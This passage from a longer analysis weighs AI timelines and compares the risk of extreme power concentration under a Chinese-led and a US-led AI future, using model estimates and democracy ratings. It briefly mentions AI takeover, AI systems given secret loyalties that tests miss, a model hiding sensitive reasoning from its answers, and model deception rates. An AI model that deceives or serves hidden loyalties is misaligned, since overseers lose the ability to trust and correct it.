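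The probabilities of the timelines can also matter more than the differences in value between them. If someone gives the short, medium and long scenarios probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and could cut takeover risk equally in each, they should weight the scenarios by 0.105, 0.082 and 0.031 using Taylor's inputs (for short timelines, 50% × 0.21). Short timelines get the most weight, although the future is better on medium ones. With probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, the weights are 0.042, 0.082 and 0.078, so medium timelines get the most. Forecasts have moved sharply towards 2027 since January, which strengthens the case for preparing for short timelines even if the model's inputs stay the same.

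One reader replied along these lines, putting the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. This reader therefore thought most people should focus on short timelines, because that work usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. Another reader doubted that focusing on short timelines does so little harm, since AI companies use the same urgency to justify advancing frontier AI.

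In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues against planning around any one date. His median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress. He wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may be relying too heavily on it in their plans.

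Ord also points out that slow projects can achieve a lot. Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage donations, has more than 10,000 members 17 years later. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees only a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. In an August interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, Ord accepted that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but rejected blanket advice to choose only projects that pay off within a year or two. He would prefer people to specialise, so that together they cover a range of dates.

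Detailed plans for a situation that may not occur for 15 years can wait, since there will be time for them later if AI is slow to arrive. This simpler objection to working on long timelines now is much weaker for work that has to build up over time. Forethought gives the example of an AI safety community in China, which would probably take many years to build and would matter most if China were leading. If people began only after China took the lead, the community would probably come too late to influence the first Chinese systems able to automate AI research.

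## Judging whether a Chinese-led future would be worth less

Part of the case against long timelines depends on the political judgment that a Chinese-led future would be worth less. In Forethought's estimates, the chance of extreme power concentration is about 50% if China gains a decisive strategic advantage, compared with 7% to 22% (depending on the author and the date) if the United States does. MacAskill also thinks good values are less likely to prevail if China dominates. Someone could accept the rest of the model and still choose a very different figure for China.

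### Why people expect worse from China

A Chinese leader who wanted to rule alone would start much closer to that goal than an American president. The Chinese Communist Party already controls the army, the courts and the press, while a president would have to overcome Congress, judges, state governments and the next election. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) places China among the countries with the lowest scores for liberal democracy, which covers fair elections, checks on the executive and protection of civil liberties.

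Weak checks also make mistakes harder to notice and correct. A participant in the online discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* argues that the world would be less likely to learn of accidents or reckless decisions in a Chinese AI project, and cites China's suppression of information about COVID's origins as a recent example. The participant concedes that the US kept the Manhattan Project secret.

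Censorship matters in the model because a near-best future requires people to improve their values through reflection and debate. Censorship already affects Chinese AI. Researchers who audited DeepSeek's language model found that politically sensitive material often appeared in its internal reasoning but not in its answers.

People disagree about how much censorship restricts debate in China. In an older forum discussion started by DMMF, someone who had taught at a Chinese university described a short list of banned subjects, including the Party, Xi Jinping, Tibet and Taiwan. They thought people in China could discuss the risks of AI freely. This is only partly reassuring, because a ban on criticising the Party also covers the question of who should control the most powerful AI.

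AI could also make repression easier and more reliable. Dictators have always needed police, soldiers and informers, who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems that watch, censor and eventually fight would make dictators much less dependent on them. This is a reason to expect any autocracy to last longer, and it applies more to China than to the US because China is already an autocracy.

### A fairly happy future that falls far short

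In an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, a writer who works on international AI governance predicts that a future led by the Chinese Communist Party would have fairly high average welfare but miss most possible value. The writer claims no particular expertise on China.

The prediction about welfare depends mainly on the idea that rulers repress people because they fear losing power. If advanced AI made rebellion impossible, the Party might tolerate more protest and dissent. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes the same argument about the Uyghur camps, which it attributes to Xi's fear of revolt. The essay adds that AI planners could avoid economic disasters such as the Great Leap Forward.

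The evidence for this prediction is weak. The author admits that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, even when firmly in power. AI would also make repression cheaper, so a secure government might keep it up out of habit or ideology. The author gives little weight to today's persecution of minorities because nearly everyone in such a future would probably be culturally Han Chinese, partly as a result of forced assimilation. The author says this future looks considerably worse to anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake.

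The claim about missing value has somewhat better support, though the items vary a lot in strength:

- The author's impression is that most recent moral progress, such as greater concern for women, ethnic minorities and animals, began in the West. This is relevant but hard to measure, and the author later called the claim "vibes-based".
- Western countries seem more likely to extend moral concern to animals, and perhaps one day to digital minds. American factory farming makes this weak evidence for the US in particular.
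- China gave 0.03% of its GDP to charity in a comparison of 24 countries, the lowest share, while the US gave 1.44%. The author puts little weight on this because the two economies and cultures differ so much.
- Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but does far better on liberalism and pluralism. This is the most useful item, because it suggests that the problem is China's system of government and not its culture. However, it is only one comparison.

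Readers of the essay also disagreed about ordinary people's values. One pointed out that belief in eternal punishment is more widespread in the West. Another cited an online survey in which about 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed creating unbearable, everlasting punishment for people who deserve it, compared with 10% to 14% of Americans. A difference that small in an online survey is weak evidence of how either government would use its power.

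The general argument for pluralism is stronger than most of these items. Nobody knows yet what the best future would look like, and a society that lets people test unfamiliar moral ideas has a better chance of finding out. Even a well-meaning government that banned such ideas might never correct its early mistakes.

### The case that China might not be much worse

A June 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, argues that a Chinese victory might not be much worse than an American one. Its author previously held the opposite view and changed position partly after hearing the political scientist Victor Shih describe how the Chinese Communist Party might respond to advanced AI. A party obsessed with keeping power has a strong motive to stop an AI system from taking it, and could place officials in companies and agencies to watch for trouble.

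The post offers some evidence that Beijing will accept slower AI progress in order to pursue other goals. China has turned away Nvidia's H200 chips and publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the US. But Beijing turned away the chips in order to help its own chipmakers, and the low investment may reflect a lack of opportunities more than restraint. The author also worries that Chinese officials would hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl.

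The post reports finding no evidence for some people's fear that censorship could teach Chinese models to deceive. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese GLM-5 had a deception rate of 14.5%, while two OpenAI models had rates of 47% and 59%. The comparison included no other American models, so it can't show that Chinese models are more honest in general.

Much of this case concerns the risk of AI takeover, which doesn't belong in Forethought's tables because they assume that no takeover happens. One participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* attributes about two fifths of the harm from a Chinese victory to a higher risk of takeover and three fifths to a worse future afterwards, so only the three fifths belong in the tables.

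**Foreign policy.** The two countries' records abroad are a better reason to doubt the American advantage. Nearly four fifths of the world's people are citizens of neither country, so *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* is right to ask how non-citizens would live under each. The US has fought many more wars than China in recent decades, and the LessWrong post accuses the US of using AI to help breach international law. The post also cites a Gallup poll in which more people worldwide disapproved than approved of each country's leadership.

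China's restraint may partly reflect its weaker position. It is expanding its armed forces quickly and claims Taiwan, and nobody has seen how it would behave with a decisive advantage. The American record shows how a dominant country can behave even with elections and a free press. That record is a reason to expect less from a US-led future, but not strong evidence that China would do better with the same power.

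**Statements about AI safety.** In the DMMF discussion, one participant thought China might be the better steward of global safety, citing Xi's concept of a "community of common destiny". Another, who had spent almost a decade in China, replied that a country with no advanced AI gives up nothing by promising restraint. Chinese models are now only six to seven months behind, so a binding limit on them would be a real sacrifice and therefore much better evidence of China's intentions than a speech.

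**Loss of control.** Some people think neither government could control a superintelligent system, so it would matter very little who built it. If the chance of AI takeover were 80% whichever country led, any difference between a Chinese-led and an American-led future would still matter, but only in the other 20% of cases.

### Would censorship protect people from persuasion?

Taylor argues that state control of information could protect people from dangerously persuasive AI. This is the main reason to think a Chinese lead could be better in one respect, and it deserves some weight, especially on long timelines, where Taylor worries most about such persuasion.

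But censorship helps only if it blocks harmful ideas and lets good ones through. The Party blocks ideas that threaten its rule, and some of those may be true and important. Its officials would also be exposed to the same AI systems. An open society could use other defences, such as the AI advisers for citizens that Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes, though nobody knows whether they would work.

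The protection would have to be very effective to offset the higher risk of extreme power concentration. By Taylor's figures for 2045, the chance of avoiding such concentration is 50% if China dominates and 93% if the US does. With everything else equal, the chance of avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining would have to be 1.86 times as high under a Chinese lead to make up the difference (0.93 ÷ 0.50). If it were 30% under an American lead, it would have to be 56% under a Chinese one.

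### Power can concentrate in a democracy too

An American lead doesn't guarantee that power stays widely shared. Forethought summarises three ways AI could make a coup easier. A leader could have AI systems built to be loyal to one person instead of to institutions. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that tests don't detect. Or a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons.

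Elections and courts work partly because rulers need other people. A president who orders something illegal needs officials and soldiers to carry it out, and workers to keep the economy running. If AI can do all these jobs, people lose most of their power to stop a president by refusing to cooperate. MacAskill therefore warns that even a democratic country could become autocratic after it gained a dominant lead. Military AI from several suppliers, oversight by more than one branch of government, and systems that refuse illegal orders could all reduce this risk.

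American democracy has also weakened recently. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* compares three ratings, converted here to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Rating | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | 85 | 75 | 57 |
| Freedom House | 90 | 84 | 81 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 80.5 | 78.5 | 76.5 |

All three US scores fell in 2025, but V-Dem's fell six times as much as Freedom House's and nine times as much as the Economist Intelligence Unit's. V-Dem, a research project that surveys thousands of experts, ranked the US 51st of 179 countries. Four of its five principal investigators think the report by Nord and colleagues uses inflated language and overstates the global decline in democracy. But they don't dispute the US figure, and they call the drop the largest one-year fall in US history.

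Most of that fall came from weaker limits on the president and less media freedom. The quality of elections hardly changed, and elections are the main way voters could reverse the other declines. The US still scores far above China, so the ratings don't support treating the two governments as equally dangerous today. But they make Taylor's 7% estimate for an American coup in 2045 look optimistic, because it depends on safeguards improving and they are now getting weaker.

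### Three comparisons that people run together

*China Derangement Syndrome* collects statements by people who want America to win the AI race. Alec Stapp, for example, wants "free open societies" to be able to defend themselves, and Sam Altman contrasts the US and its allies with authoritarian countries. These statements compare democracy with autocracy, but people draw a conclusion from them about the US and China.

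The case for democracy over autocracy is the strongest argument that a Chinese-led future would be worth less, because it rests on general reasons to want checks on rulers and open debate. It supports an American lead only to the extent that America's democratic institutions control the most advanced AI. If one company or a few officials controlled that AI in secret, voters would have little say even in a healthy democracy.

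A comparison of **the US and China as they are now** has to account for the decline in American checks and balances, both countries' foreign policies and their treatment of minorities. On the evidence above, the US still has a lower risk of one-person rule and more freedom to debate values, but its advantage is smaller than a comparison of ideal types suggests. The comparison of current governments is the right one for 2027, when both will probably be much as they are today.

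Forethought expects a Chinese lead to become likely only on long timelines, so judging it means comparing the governments of 2035 or 2045. The 50% figure therefore matters most for the years about which today's evidence on China is least reliable.

### Can today's governments be projected that far?

Xi Jinping will be 82 at the end of 2035 and 92 at the end of 2045, so someone else will probably be leading China by the later date. The United States will have held two more presidential elections by the end of 2035 and five by the end of 2045. But a new leader can leave a system of government intact, and the Party has survived several changes of leader.

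Some countries have changed much faster than these timelines require. The Gambia's score on V-Dem's index rose by 0.41 on a scale of 0 to 1 between 2016 and 2025, about as long as from now to 2035. But according to Nord and colleagues, the eight countries now becoming more democratic without having recently declined have only 40 million people between them, so they are a poor guide to China.

Poland and Brazil are somewhat better comparisons for the US. In both, democracy weakened for several years and began to recover after voters replaced the government, though Poland still hasn't returned to its 2015 democracy score. Most such recoveries begin around the end of the first electoral cycle. But worldwide, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, while 18 were becoming more democratic.

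Extending one year's trend would be a mistake. If the American score kept falling at its 2025 rate, it would reach zero in a little over three years, which is implausible. V-Dem's principal investigators warn against this kind of extrapolation.

A better approach is to allow for either country's political system to change. Suppose there is a 10% chance by 2035 and a 20% chance by 2045 that China has become a democracy with a 10% risk of extreme power concentration, and the same chances that the US has become an autocracy with a 50% risk. The average risk for 2045 then falls from 50% to 42% if China dominates and rises from 7% to about 16% if the US does. These chances are illustrative, and one-party rule in China may well be more stable than they imply. Even so, risks of roughly 42% and 16% seem easier to defend for 2045 than 50% and 7%.

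### How much the dispute changes the result

The table applies different assumptions to Taylor's estimates of each country's chance of gaining a decisive advantage (30% for China and 55% for the US in 2035, then 50% for China and 35% for the US in 2045).

| Assumption about extreme power concentration | Total risk in 2035 | Total risk in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's risks: 50% for China, 10% then 7% for the US | 20.5% | 27.5% |
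| Either country may have changed its system | 21.5% | 26.5% |
| 30% for China, Taylor's risks for the US | 14.5% | 17.5% |
| 15% for China, Taylor's risks for the US | 10% | 10% |
| 10% for both countries | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 50% for both countries | 42.5% | 42.5% |

If the risk is the same in both countries, which one leads doesn't affect this step. The total is the shared risk multiplied by the 85% chance that either country dominates, so a forecaster could move 20 percentage points from the US to China without changing it. The result would depend on how likely it is that any country dominates and how well the dominant country guards against a coup.

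Taylor expects the American risk to fall between 2035 and 2045, so the disadvantage of long timelines disappears from this row once the Chinese risk falls to about 15%, even though the two risks still differ.

But medium timelines keep most of their overall advantage. With a 10% risk in both countries, Taylor's value is 0.31 for 2035 and 0.19 for 2045, a ratio of 1.6, down from about 1.75. Someone who also thinks good values are as likely to prevail in 2045 as in 2035, whoever leads, would raise the 2045 value to 0.23. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the row on reflection and bargaining.

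MacAskill's result depends much more on the answer. With a 10% risk in both countries and his 2035 estimate for good values at both dates, the future is worth 0.073 in 2035 and 0.070 in 2045. So a reader who shares his other assumptions but thinks China would be no worse a leader than the US has almost no reason to value medium timelines above long ones.
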